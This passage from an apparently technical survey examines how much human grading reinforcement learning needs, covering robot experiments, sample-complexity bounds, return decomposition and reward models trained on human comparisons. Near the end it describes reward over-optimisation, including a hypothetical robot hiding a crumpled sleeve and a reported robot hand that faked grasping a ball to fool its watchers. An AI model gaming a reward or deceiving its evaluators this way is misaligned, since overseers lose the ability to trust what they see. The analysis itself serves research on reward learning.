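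$$P(s_i \text{ judged closer than } s_j) = \frac{e^{-d(s_i,g)}}{e^{-d(s_i,g)} + e^{-d(s_j,g)}}.$$

The robot used these distances to choose where to explore next, preferring places near the goal that it could probably reach from its current position. It learned the movements from its own records, which contained an example of how to reach every situation it had been in. A wrong answer could send the robot exploring in a poor direction but did not directly reward a bad movement, so occasional answers from untrained people were good enough.

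In one run on a real robot, 40 people gave 453 answers over eight hours. In another, 22 people gave 200 answers in an hour. At five seconds per answer, that is 38 minutes of human work in the first run and 17 in the second, not counting about ten demonstrations. But the workers compared single moments, and judging whole episodes remotely would take longer.

| System and task | Training episodes | Length of an episode | Human time for judging | Result |
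|---|---|---|---|---|
| NJFun | 311 calls | 3 to 11 user utterances; minutes not reported | none for the reward; time for callers' ratings not reported | completed tasks: 52% to 64% |
| RECAP, T-shirts and shorts | 600 | limit of 200 s | not reported | 50% more folds per hour |
| RECAP, varied laundry | 450, plus 287 with corrections | limit of 500 s | not reported | folds per hour more than doubled for button-up shirts |
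| RECAP, collar facing up | 1,200 or about 1,660 | limit of 200 s | not reported | 97% success |
| RECAP, boxes | 1,200, plus 720 with corrections | limit of 600 s | not reported | boxes per hour doubled |
| RECAP, espresso | 414, plus 429 with corrections | limit of 200 s | not reported | drinks per hour more than doubled |
| HIL-SERL | 1 to 6 hours of training per task | 2.4 to 13.6 s once trained | about 5 minutes of examples for the detector | 100% success on each task |
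| GEAR | continuous practice for 8 hours and 1 hour | no resets between attempts | 453 and 200 comparisons | learned on real robots without resets |

### The person who is already there

Grading was affordable partly because episodes were slow and partly because each one already included an operator's wages. Suppose a folding attempt takes 200 seconds and a reset 30 seconds, the robot costs $2 an hour, and an operator paid $30 an hour attends to it throughout. Each episode then costs $2.04. Ten seconds of judging adds 8 cents, so $\rho$ is 4%. If one operator looks after four robots, the episode costs 61 cents and $\rho$ rises to 14%.

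If the robot resets the scene by itself and nobody has to be present, the attempt still takes 200 seconds but costs only 11 cents. Paying a person to watch the video at normal speed and then judge it costs $1.75, about 16 times as much as the episode. Grading only from a photograph of the folded shirt would bring the cost of the grade back down to 8 cents, but a photograph doesn't show how the robot treated the shirt while folding it.

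The robot is equally slow both times, but in the first case the operator has already seen the attempt. Amin and colleagues suggest automatic resets as one way to improve their system. If automatic resets work, grading will make up a larger share of the remaining human work.

Even a grade that takes very little effort to give may not be the best reward. A person took part in every NJFun call, and another supervised HIL-SERL's training, yet both projects used a program to compute the reward. NJFun's program could check exactly whether the task was completed, while HIL-SERL's needed five minutes of examples, which saved the supervisor from grading every attempt.

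The small number of episodes also kept the total grading time low. NJFun had only 42 two-way choices to learn, and RECAP started with policies that could already do much of the task. Slow episodes push researchers towards problems and methods that need few of them. At 200 seconds per attempt, one robot would have to run continuously for 231 days to make 100,000 attempts, so researchers would probably abandon a method that needed that many even if grading took no time.

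### Simulated robots and language models

Simulated episodes need no operator and cost very little. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) used about 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four simulated robot tasks, 13 times as many as RECAP's T-shirt experiment. The learner received success labels for only 181 to 371 episodes per task. These labels came from the simulator, so the study does not measure human work. A person who spent ten seconds judging each of the 8,000 episodes for one task would need about 22 hours, plus the time to watch them.

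Language models produce far more episodes. The earlier example has 512,000 responses, about 850 times the number of episodes in the T-shirt experiment. In the MiniMax-M1 example with 16 responses per sample, compute costs about 22 cents per response and a one-minute grade costs 50 cents, so $\rho$ is about 2.2, compared with 0.04 for the attended robot. Training can continue without anyone reading the responses, so all the reading time counts as grading.

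Longer tasks make each episode more expensive, but they don't come with an operator who watches the work. An office agent may spend longer on a report than a robot takes to fold a shirt, and the expert who grades the report has to start reading from the beginning. Erdil and colleagues project $480 in compute for 64 attempts, or $7.50 per attempt. Half an hour of an expert's time costs $40 at the wage assumed earlier, so $\rho$ is above 5.

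## How many graded episodes a learner needs

The minimum number of episodes $N$ depends largely on credit assignment. Each episode gets one grade for all its actions, so the learner needs enough episodes to separate the actions' effects.

### A worked example

Suppose an episode has $H$ steps and the agent chooses between two actions at each. The right action adds $1/H$ to the score and the wrong one adds nothing, so a perfect episode scores 1. The agent starts out choosing randomly and independently at each step, and a person reports the exact score at the end.

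To find the better action at step 3, the learner can sort the episodes by what the agent did there and compare the average scores of the two groups. The averages should differ by $1/H$. But the other $H-1$ choices also vary, which gives the scores within each group a variance of $(H-1)/4H^2$. With $n$ episodes split evenly between the groups, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{H-1}{4H^2}\left(\frac{2}{n}+\frac{2}{n}\right)} = \frac{1}{H}\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{n}}.$$

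To estimate the effect with a standard error half its size, the learner needs $n = 4(H-1)$ episodes, where $H$ is the number of steps in each episode. That is 36 episodes for 10 steps and 396 for 100 steps. If the person instead gave an exact reward after each step, the learner could measure the effect immediately.

The learner can use the same episodes for every step, regrouping them by the action at step 4, then step 5, and so on. At a minute per grade, 396 episodes take 6.6 hours. Each step's estimate still has about a 2% chance of favoring the wrong action, so with 100 steps the learner would get about two of them wrong.

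The policy gradient matches these numbers only if the algorithm subtracts the average grade from every grade. Without this step, even a mediocre episode with a score of 0.5 makes all its actions more probable, and these increases cancel out only over many episodes. The same precision then takes $4(H^2+H-1)$ episodes, or 436 for 10 steps and 40,396 for 100. Subtracting the average takes no extra human work. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains that subtracting a baseline reduces the variance without changing which policy is best. Algorithms that compare several attempts at the same task use the group's average as the baseline.

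The learner needs even fewer episodes if it estimates the effects of all the steps together. If the scores are exact, about $H+1$ episodes give it enough equations to solve for the effects of all $H$ steps, so 11 episodes are enough for 10 steps and 101 for 100.

This advantage shrinks when the grader is inconsistent. If the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, both methods need about $16H^2\sigma^2$ additional episodes. For 100 steps and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 1,600 more, which brings the totals to about 1,700 and 2,000.

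Replacing the score with a pass or a fail can raise the number much further, depending on how the grader decides:

| What the learner receives | Episodes for 10 steps | Episodes for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward for each step | 1 | 1 |
| Exact score, all steps estimated together | about 11 | about 101 |
| Exact score, one step at a time | 36 | 396 |
| Pass if at least half the actions are right | 58 | 623 |
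| Pass with a probability equal to the score | 396 | 39,996 |
| Pass only if every action is right | 1,024 on average until the first pass | about $10^{30}$ |

The exact-reward rows assume the learner knows that one of the two actions is right. The pass-or-fail rows use the same precision as before, except the last. In that row, a single pass reveals every right action, but the agent first has to pass by chance.

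Pass/fail grading with a fixed bar near the middle of the agent's scores needs only slightly more graded episodes than exact scoring. But the bar stops being useful once the agent clears it every time, and many real tasks have a strict standard from the start. Under a strict standard, the number of episodes needed depends heavily on the starting policy. If passing requires getting all 100 steps right, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time passes about once in 37,600 attempts, while one that is right 99% of the time passes in 37% of attempts. Demonstrations save so much grading partly because they improve the starting policy, even if they leave many mistakes for the grades to correct.

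### Guarantees for sums, passes and levels

In the example, the agent's choices do not affect which situations it meets later. Usually they do, and the learner also has to decide which parts of the task to explore. Theorists measure how well it does this by the regret mentioned earlier, here written as

$$\mathcal{R}(N) = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(V_\star - V^{(t)}\big),$$

where $V_\star$ is the average grade of the best policy and $V^{(t)}$ is the average grade of the policy used in episode $t$. If regret grows as $C\sqrt{N}$, the average shortfall per episode is $C/\sqrt{N}$. It shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes four times as many grades.

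Efroni and colleagues obtain this rate for grades that are noisy sums of step rewards. Their least-squares estimate of those rewards after $k$ episodes is

$$\hat r_k = \arg\min_r \sum_{l=1}^{k}\big(\langle \hat d_l, r\rangle - \hat V_l\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert r\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat d_l$ counts how often each combination of situation and action occurred in episode $l$, and $\hat V_l$ is that episode's score. The last term keeps the estimates small until there is enough data. The learner then favours policies that either look good or would resolve uncertainty about the rewards.

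With $S$ situations and $A$ actions, and with known rules for how actions change the situation, the regret is at most about $SAH\sqrt{N}$. For the 10-step example, this is $200\sqrt{N}$, on a scale where a perfect episode scores 10. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner would need 40,000 episodes to guarantee an average shortfall of at most 1 point, while the simple comparison needed 36. The guarantee is a poor basis for a grading budget because it covers every problem of that size, including much harder ones.

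That version of the algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems. A faster version has a regret of about $(SA)^{3/2}H\sqrt{N}$. Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of episodes the plain policy gradient needs can grow exponentially with $H$ if good behaviour is hard to find by chance. They conjecture that a bonus for exploring would fix this.

Chatterji and colleagues prove a $\sqrt{N}$ rate for one pass-or-fail label per episode. Their learner fits the weights of the logistic model to all the grades so far. It then adds a bonus to the predicted chance of a pass for trajectories unlike those already graded, and another for actions it has rarely tried. Part of the regret bound is

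$$\sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3 + B^{3/2}\big)\sqrt{N},$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe a trajectory and $B$ limits the size of the weights. $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is a trajectory's chance of passing. It is 4 if every trajectory passes half the time, but at least 51 if some pass only 2% of the time. Extreme chances make the bound worse because nearly identical grades reveal little about what separates one trajectory from another.

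For scores on $K$ levels, Elahi and colleagues also prove a $\sqrt{N}$ rate, up to logarithms, if the learner already knows how actions change the situation. Their model gives each level its own weights, and a trajectory's chance of receiving a level grows with the exponential of the trajectory's features, weighted for that level. The bound contains a factor of $\exp(8B)$, which is about 3,000 when $B = 1$. To avoid such constants in their experiments, they used a simpler confidence interval than the one in the proof. The bound also grows with $K$, partly because the scores run up to $K-1$, so it does not show that using more levels reduces the number of grades needed.

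Dividing the episode helps in theory when the grades are pass or fail. Du and colleagues analyse episodes cut into $m$ equal segments, each graded separately. Their regret bound contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. When a long episode's total reward is very high or very low, the logistic curve is almost flat there, so a better or worse action hardly changes the chance of a pass. Shorter segments have smaller totals, where the curve is steeper.

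Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend this to problems with too many situations to list, and prove a lower bound with the same exponential factor. If $Hr_{\max} = 10$, the bound implies that a learner given one grade for the whole episode needs roughly 600 times as many episodes as one given a grade for each of five segments. This is an extreme case, in which the best possible episode passes 99.995% of the time and the worst almost never passes. If the learner instead receives the sum of the rewards in each segment, the number of segments barely matters. Liu and colleagues also analyzed letting the learner choose where to cut, but found no substantial benefit over equal segments.

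A person who grades an episode in segments still watches the whole episode and has to make $m$ judgements. The learner also needs the trajectory, which is the record of what happened. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Zhuo and colleagues that a learner which sees only the total can need a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $H$.

### When one grade per episode is enough

A real robot's camera rarely shows the same image twice, so a learner needs a neural network or another function that generalises from one situation to similar ones. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study this case without assuming that the rewards are linear. They measure the difficulty of exploring by the coverability

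$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\max_{h,\pi,s,a}\frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}.$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in situation $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$, and $\mu_h$ is one fixed mixture of situations and actions for that step. A small $C_{\text{cov}}$ means that a single mixture covers, reasonably well, everything any policy might do. In the worked example, an even mixture of the two actions gives $C_{\text{cov}} = 2$.

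Their algorithm considers many possible reward functions $R$ and value functions $f$, and in each round picks the pair that maximises

$$\lambda f_1(s_1) - \mathcal{L}^{\text{BE}}(f;R) - \mathcal{L}^{\text{RM}}(R).$$

$\mathcal{L}^{\text{RM}}$ is the squared gap between the observed grades and the sums of the proposed step rewards. $\mathcal{L}^{\text{BE}}$ measures how inconsistent the value function is with those rewards and the observed changes of situation. The first term of the objective favours pairs that predict a high grade from the starting situation $s_1$, so the learner tries any promising explanation that the grades have not ruled out.

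Each round produces $H$ episodes. In the first, the new policy takes one step and a fixed reference policy finishes the episode. In the second, the new policy takes two steps before the switch, and so on. Varying the switch point helps separate the contributions of the steps, but every episode needs a grade.

If the total reward is at most 1, the algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy after about

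$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to logarithms and a term for the size of the function classes. Those classes must contain good approximations of the true rewards and values, and must satisfy a further condition called completeness. In the 10-step example with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression gives 200,000 episodes, or about 3,300 hours at a minute per grade. Like Efroni and colleagues' bound, it is far above what such an easy problem needs. A comparable guarantee for learning with step rewards is lower by a factor of about $H$.

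The algorithm is also hard to run, because each round requires solving one optimisation problem inside another. For worlds where an action always has the same consequence, Chen and colleagues give a simpler version that needs neither a separate reward model nor the completeness condition.

They also construct a two-step problem in which whole-episode grades are nearly useless. There is a secret direction $v$ in $d$-dimensional space, and the agent picks a direction $a$ from a long list of candidates. The two steps then pay

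$$R_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\max(0, \langle a,v\rangle - b) + \langle a,v\rangle + 1\big], \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

The product $\langle a,v\rangle$ is larger the closer the guess $a$ is to the secret $v$, so a learner that sees the rewards separately can use every guess to locate $v$, and needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. A grade for the whole episode shows only the sum of the rewards. The two $\langle a,v\rangle$ terms cancel in that sum, leaving $\tfrac{2}{3}$ plus a bonus, and the threshold $b$ is high enough that only the correct guess earns the bonus. The learner can then do no better than try the candidates one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$. For $d = 200$, the construction allows about $4 \times 10^{17}$ candidates.

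This does not contradict the general guarantee, because $C_{\text{cov}}$ is enormous when each of so many candidates leads somewhere different. In real tasks, early gains and later losses are unlikely to cancel so exactly, but partial cancellation is plausible. For example, a robot that skips flattening the shirt saves time at first, then loses it while folding.

Chen and colleagues' third result is about the order of learning. The obvious approach is to fit a model of the rewards to the grades and then explore as if the model were correct. They show that this can fail forever, even with exact grades. In their example, every episode passes through the same two situations, and only the action in the second situation matters:

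| | Reward in the first situation | Second situation, action 1 | Second situation, action 2 | Total with action 1 | Total with action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Wrong model | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner has only tried action 2, both rows fit its grades perfectly. If it settles on the wrong model, it concludes that action 2 is better and never tries action 1, so it never gets a grade that would correct it. With the joint method, the learner would try action 1 because the true rewards also fit the grades and allow a total of 0.40. The resulting grade would rule out the wrong model.

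The loss here is only 0.01, and an occasional random action would also get the learner out of the trap. But with pass-or-fail grades, the learner would need to try action 1 about 2,400 times to tell a 40% pass rate from 38% with the precision used earlier. In practice, developers usually fit the reward model first, so they have to make sure the policy keeps trying behaviour the model rates slightly lower.

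### Learning from old grades

A developer who already has graded episodes may not need new ones. Learning from a fixed set of episodes is called offline reinforcement learning. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how many graded episodes such a set must contain. Their learner also fits step rewards and values together, but it is pessimistic, meaning that among the explanations that fit the data, it favours those that rate its own policy low. The learner cannot try out new behaviour to check its estimates, so pessimism protects it from behaviour that looks good only because the data contain too few examples of it.

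The method needs about $H^4C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where each step is worth up to 1 and the whole episode up to $H$. $C_{sa}$ is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the best policy takes an action in a situation to how often the policy that produced the data does. If the best policy would use the best way to hold a collar 100 times as often as it appears in the data, $C_{sa}$ is at least 100.

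Ren and Xie also prove that no method can improve on the factor $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. Their hard case is close to the worked example, a fixed chain of situations with two actions in each. If $\varepsilon$ is a share $\eta$ of the maximum score, the factor becomes $H^2/\eta^2$, which grows with the square of the number of steps. The number of episodes needed in the worked example grows in the same way when the grader passes an episode with a probability equal to its score.

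With a reward for every step, the known lower bound has $H^3$ in place of $H^4$, so one grade per episode can require $H$ times as many episodes. Step rewards require $H$ judgements per episode, so on these figures the total number of judgements is about the same, but a person grading whole episodes must watch $H$ times as many episodes. In this theory, the reason to use whole-episode grades is that people can give them when they can't judge single steps, or can give them more accurately.

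The result changes if an episode passes only when every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that an offline learner may then need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, or about a million for 20 steps, even if the data include each right action about half the time. Almost every grade is then an uninformative fail. They also identify conditions under which other non-additive standards remain learnable, but the learner has to know in advance how the step results combine into the grade.

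### Spreading the grade over the steps

Return decomposition is a practical way to deal with a single late reward. A model learns to divide the final grade among the steps, and the policy then trains on these step rewards. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced an influential version in which a network with a memory predicts the final reward from the episode so far. Each step receives the change in the prediction,

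$$\hat r_t = g(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_t,a_t) - g(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

If dropping a sleeve lowers the robot's predicted chance of a good fold from 0.8 to 0.3, that step receives a reward of −0.5. In one test with a reward delay of 10, ordinary Monte Carlo learning, which credits each action with the total reward that followed it, needed about three times as much training as RUDDER. At a delay of 50, it needed about 19 times as much, though the results varied widely between trials. A program generated the rewards in this test, so they lacked the inconsistency of human grades.

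Other methods skip predictions for partial episodes. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several of them. The most direct fits step rewards whose sum matches the final reward, much as Efroni and colleagues do, but with a neural network. The simplest gives every step an equal share. Randomized return decomposition lies between the two, fitting the rewards of a random sample of steps from each episode to the final reward. Sampling reduces the computation needed for long episodes but makes the estimates less accurate.

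Decomposition reduces the number of grades needed when most of the uncertainty comes from the agent's other actions, because the model can account for those. It adds no information about what the grader wants. In the 100-step example with exact scores, estimating the steps together cut the number of episodes from 396 to about 101. If the grader instead passes each episode with a probability equal to its score, most of the uncertainty comes from the grade itself, and the same method would reduce the 39,996 episodes by less than 1%. Decomposition also requires situations to recur, so that the model can learn from one episode how much a dropped sleeve lowers the score in another.

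*RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's idea to the reasoning of language models, dividing it into segments and crediting each one by how much it changed the expected final reward. The direct way to estimate that change is to have the model finish its answer several times from the end of each segment, but *RREDCoT* rejects this as too slow for online training unless the segments are few and coarse. Human grading would make it worse, since eight continuations from each of 20 segments would add 160 answers to grade for every original one. Instead of sampling continuations, *RREDCoT* relies on a small set of known reference answers, but when such answers exist, a program can often do the grading in place of people.

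*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses explanations to decide where in an episode to place the reward. If the collar ended up face down because of how the robot laid out the shirt, the method moves part of the reward back to when the robot laid it out, and further back if an earlier grasp explains the layout. The method changes when the reward arrives but not its total, so redistribution cannot raise a bad episode's total.

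In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained to judge whether a solution was correct, with rewards only for the final verdict, also became better at finding the first mistake. The gains were smaller and less consistent for agent tasks than for mathematics. An agent may fail because it never looked for a piece of evidence, and then the record contains no clearly wrong step.

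Adding a score for each step can lower the success rate. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, tested a variant that added step scores to the reward for the whole attempt. For one model, the success rate on test tasks changed by −1.7, +1.5 and −10.0 percentage points in three kinds of software. This was only one way of adding step scores, but it shows that more detailed feedback does not necessarily reduce the number of episodes a learner needs.

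### How real graders differ from the models

The theorems assume that the grader follows a formula, but people depart from it in several ways. Their grades are often not sums, since one torn sleeve can outweigh a hundred careful movements. People may also react to things the learner does not record, such as the sound of a straining motor. Chatterji and colleagues assume that the learner knows which features of the trajectory determine the chance of a pass, but nobody can list everything that influences a person's opinion.

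The proofs also assume that the grading standard stays the same and that graders' errors average out. If a grader becomes stricter over the week, the learner may treat the lower grades as a decline in the robot's performance. If all the graders overlook the same fault, more grades only increase the learner's confidence that the fault doesn't matter.

Random mistakes are less serious, at least when passes and fails are about equally common. If a grader gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, the difference in pass rates between a good and a bad action shrinks by a fifth, and the learner needs about 1.6 times as many episodes. A majority vote of three independent graders would reduce that factor to about 1.1 but triple the grading per episode. Unless the episodes themselves are expensive, it is cheaper to use one grader per episode ($k = 1$) and grade more episodes.

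The same error rate does much more damage when few attempts succeed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed. A grader who is wrong 10% of the time passes 18 of these and 98 failures, so 84% of the passes are false. Having a second person check only the 116 passes adds less than 12% to the number of grades. If that person is also wrong 10% of the time, independently of the first, about 16 true passes and 10 false ones remain.

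## Training a model to predict the grade, and keeping it current

If a task needs many episodes, a developer can still reduce the grading hours by lowering $f$, the share of episodes that people grade. A reward model learns to predict people's grades, and its predictions serve as rewards for the remaining episodes. In the earlier example with 512,000 responses, grading 1% of them would cut the work from 8,533 hours to 85. Whether 1% is enough depends on how hard the grade is to predict and how much the agent's behaviour changes during training.

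### Fitting step rewards to the grades

The most direct reward model works like return decomposition: a network learns step rewards $\hat r$ that add up to each graded episode's grade. With $n$ graded episodes, training minimises the squared error

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(G(\tau_i)-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat r(s_t^i,a_t^i)\Big)^2.$$

The fitted model can score an episode that nobody has graded by adding up the rewards it predicts for each step. If it has learned a penalty for dropping a sleeve, it can apply that penalty to thousands of other attempts, as long as it recognises a dropped sleeve in the camera images.

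*Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by El Asri, Piot and colleagues (2016), presented an early method for learning rewards from scores for whole trajectories. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. According to *Using Graph-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Identify Winning Strategies in Diplomacy Games* (2021), the expert in the score-based version instead scores the trajectories of players at any skill level, and the method allows for mistakes in the scores. Bad attempts are therefore useful too, and the expert only has to recognise good play.

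Many sets of step rewards can add up to the same grades. A learner that fits step rewards first and explores afterwards can get stuck on the wrong set, as the example with two situations showed.

### Learning from comparisons of short clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons instead of grades and used them to teach simulated robots and Atari players. Three processes ran at the same time:

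1. The policy acted in the simulation, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
2. A program picked pairs of clips from the policy's recent behaviour, and a person chose the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model trained on the comparisons collected so far.

The agent did not have to wait for answers. The person could also call a pair a tie. If the person said that the clips could not be compared, the program discarded the pair.

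To learn from a comparison, the reward model needs a rule that turns rewards into a predicted choice. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$\hat P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}},\qquad \hat R_i=\sum_t \hat r(s_t^i,a_t^i).$$

$\hat R_i$ is the total predicted reward in clip $i$. If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts that the person will prefer the first clip 73% of the time. GEAR's formula for choosing the situation closer to the goal has the same form, with distances in place of rewards. Training then minimises

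$$-\sum\big(\mu_1\log\hat P_1+\mu_2\log\hat P_2\big),$$

where $\hat P_1$ and $\hat P_2$ are the predicted chances of each choice, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ record the actual answer: 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 for the second, and one half each for a tie.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of the answers were random. This caps every prediction at 95%, so one careless answer cannot distort the model much.

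They trained several reward models, usually three, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled outputs. More human answers seemed likely to help where the models disagreed, so the program sampled ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people the ones on which the predictions differed most.

### How much human time the comparisons took

In eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons per task were enough to come close to training on the true reward, although the human answers were sometimes only half as useful as the same number of answers computed from that reward. On the Ant task, which uses a four-legged robot, the human answers worked better than the computed ones because people had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

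People made 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, with mixed results. Even when a program gave the answers by checking the game score, the agents never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Space Invaders or Breakout, and they learned Seaquest and Q\*bert more slowly. With human answers, the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level. In most games, 5,500 human answers worked about as well as 3,300 from the program. The exception was Enduro, a racing game in which an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and their agent did better than one trained on the true reward with the same algorithm. Each result with human answers comes from a single run.

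Each comparison took 3 to 5 seconds, and the experiments took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. Because the two costs were already similar, they concluded that further reductions in human feedback would bring diminishing returns.

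They claimed that the reward model reduced the need for human interaction by a factor of roughly 1,000. The size of the reduction depends on what one counts. An Atari run had 50 million steps, which is about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Watching all of it at normal speed would take about 185 times as long as the comparisons, which took 5 hours. Scoring every step separately would require 50 million judgements instead of 5,500, or about 9,000 times as many.

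People in these experiments compared clips of one to two seconds rather than grading whole episodes, and were instructed to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. The experiments needed less human time because people judged only a small share of the behaviour and each judgement took seconds. Christiano and colleagues estimated that comparing whole trajectories, as some earlier researchers had done, would take about ten times as much human time per comparison.

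Short clips also limit what people can express. In the laundry task from *ALOE*, a two-second clip of flattening may not show whether the robot has already started to fold, so the person cannot tell whether to reward it.

### Scores, clip length and the choice of clips

Christiano and colleagues then changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. These tests used answers computed from the true reward, so they measure how well the algorithm learns without human inconsistency.

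In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip, using squared error as in the direct method above. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than these scores. They think this is because the rewards varied a lot in size, which made the totals hard to predict. On Atari, where they had reduced every reward to little more than its sign, scores worked better in some games and comparisons in others.

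This result is less damaging to pass-or-fail grades, since those grades don't vary in size. But Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They give no figures for this finding, though it was their main reason for using comparisons.

Clip length also mattered. Single frames worked much worse than clips, and the model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. With longer ones, judging time grew roughly in line with length, so Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

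If the same pattern holds for much longer recordings, a grade for a whole episode teaches the model more than an answer about a clip, but less per minute of watching. Clips would then be a better use of graders' time whenever the quality of an episode is roughly the sum of its moments. The tests did not include whole episodes, though, and for tasks like the laundry example, the context lost by showing only clips could matter more than the time saved.

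Picking the pairs on which the reward models disagreed did not clearly help, and in some tasks it gave worse results than picking pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, went back to random pairs because the disagreement method had brought no improvement and had slowed down the updates.

Ibarz and colleagues also started the agent from demonstrations, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons beat one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. On Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent almost never finds a reward by accident, comparisons alone achieved nothing. A reward model can only learn about behaviour the agent shows, so it does not help an agent that never does anything worth rewarding.

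### Why the grading has to continue

In another test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which made rallies very long. The early clips came from a policy that played badly, so the reward model apparently learned from them to penalize missing the ball but not enough about how to score, and its rewards gave the agent little further guidance once it stopped missing.

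In the full method, people kept answering throughout the run, but less and less often. On Atari, they gave 500 answers about an untrained policy at the start. After 45 million steps, the planned rate was a tenth of the initial rate. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that new ones counted for more.

A worse problem than the Pong agent's lack of guidance arises when the reward model gives high rewards to unfamiliar behaviour that is bad. Training favours whatever earns the most predicted reward, including behaviour that the model overrates by mistake. Suppose all the early graded shirts with a smooth front were also well folded. The reward model may learn to reward smooth fronts, and the robot may then learn to hide a crumpled sleeve underneath, which no early grade penalised.

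This is over-optimisation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its usual course, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the real quality eventually falls. A developer who watches only the predicted reward will miss the decline.

### Measuring over-optimisation

Measuring the effect requires knowing the true quality of many answers, which would be expensive with human graders. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human graders with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then trained language models from the GPT-3 series against those smaller models.

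Gao and colleagues measured how far each policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's answers become less like the original ones. With $d$ for the square root of this divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning followed the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$\alpha$ describes how much the policy gains at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. The score rises to a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and then falls. With larger reward models, $\alpha$ stayed about the same and $\beta$ shrank. As an illustration, if $\alpha$ is 1, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a divergence of about 20 to about 106 and raise the best score from 1.8 to 3.1.

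More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making 2,000 comparisons takes less than three hours at five seconds each, or 33 hours at a minute each. The threshold is specific to this kind of task, since Christiano and colleagues' robots learned from 700. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve it.

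Gao and colleagues distinguish two sources of error, noise in the predictions and answers unlike any in the training data. If predictions are partly random, the answers with the highest predicted rewards are partly lucky, and the real gain is smaller than the predicted one. Under simple assumptions, though, noise never turns the gain into a loss. They blame the decline mainly on the second source. For example, longer answers may be better within the range the reward model has seen, so it learns to reward length and keeps doing so for answers that are far too long.

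New comparisons of the policy's current answers can correct this error. Gao and colleagues worked out how much such updates should help if a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $q$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log q).$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.4$ and $d=10$, one round gives a score of 0.8, two rounds give 3.6 and four give 6.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount to the score, but it also doubles the human work if every round needs an equally large batch of judgements. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

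Their study also leaves out mistakes by the graders, though they mention a robot hand in an earlier experiment that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, because that was enough to convince the people watching. New grades from the same people watching the same camera view would reward the trick again.

### More judgements or more rounds

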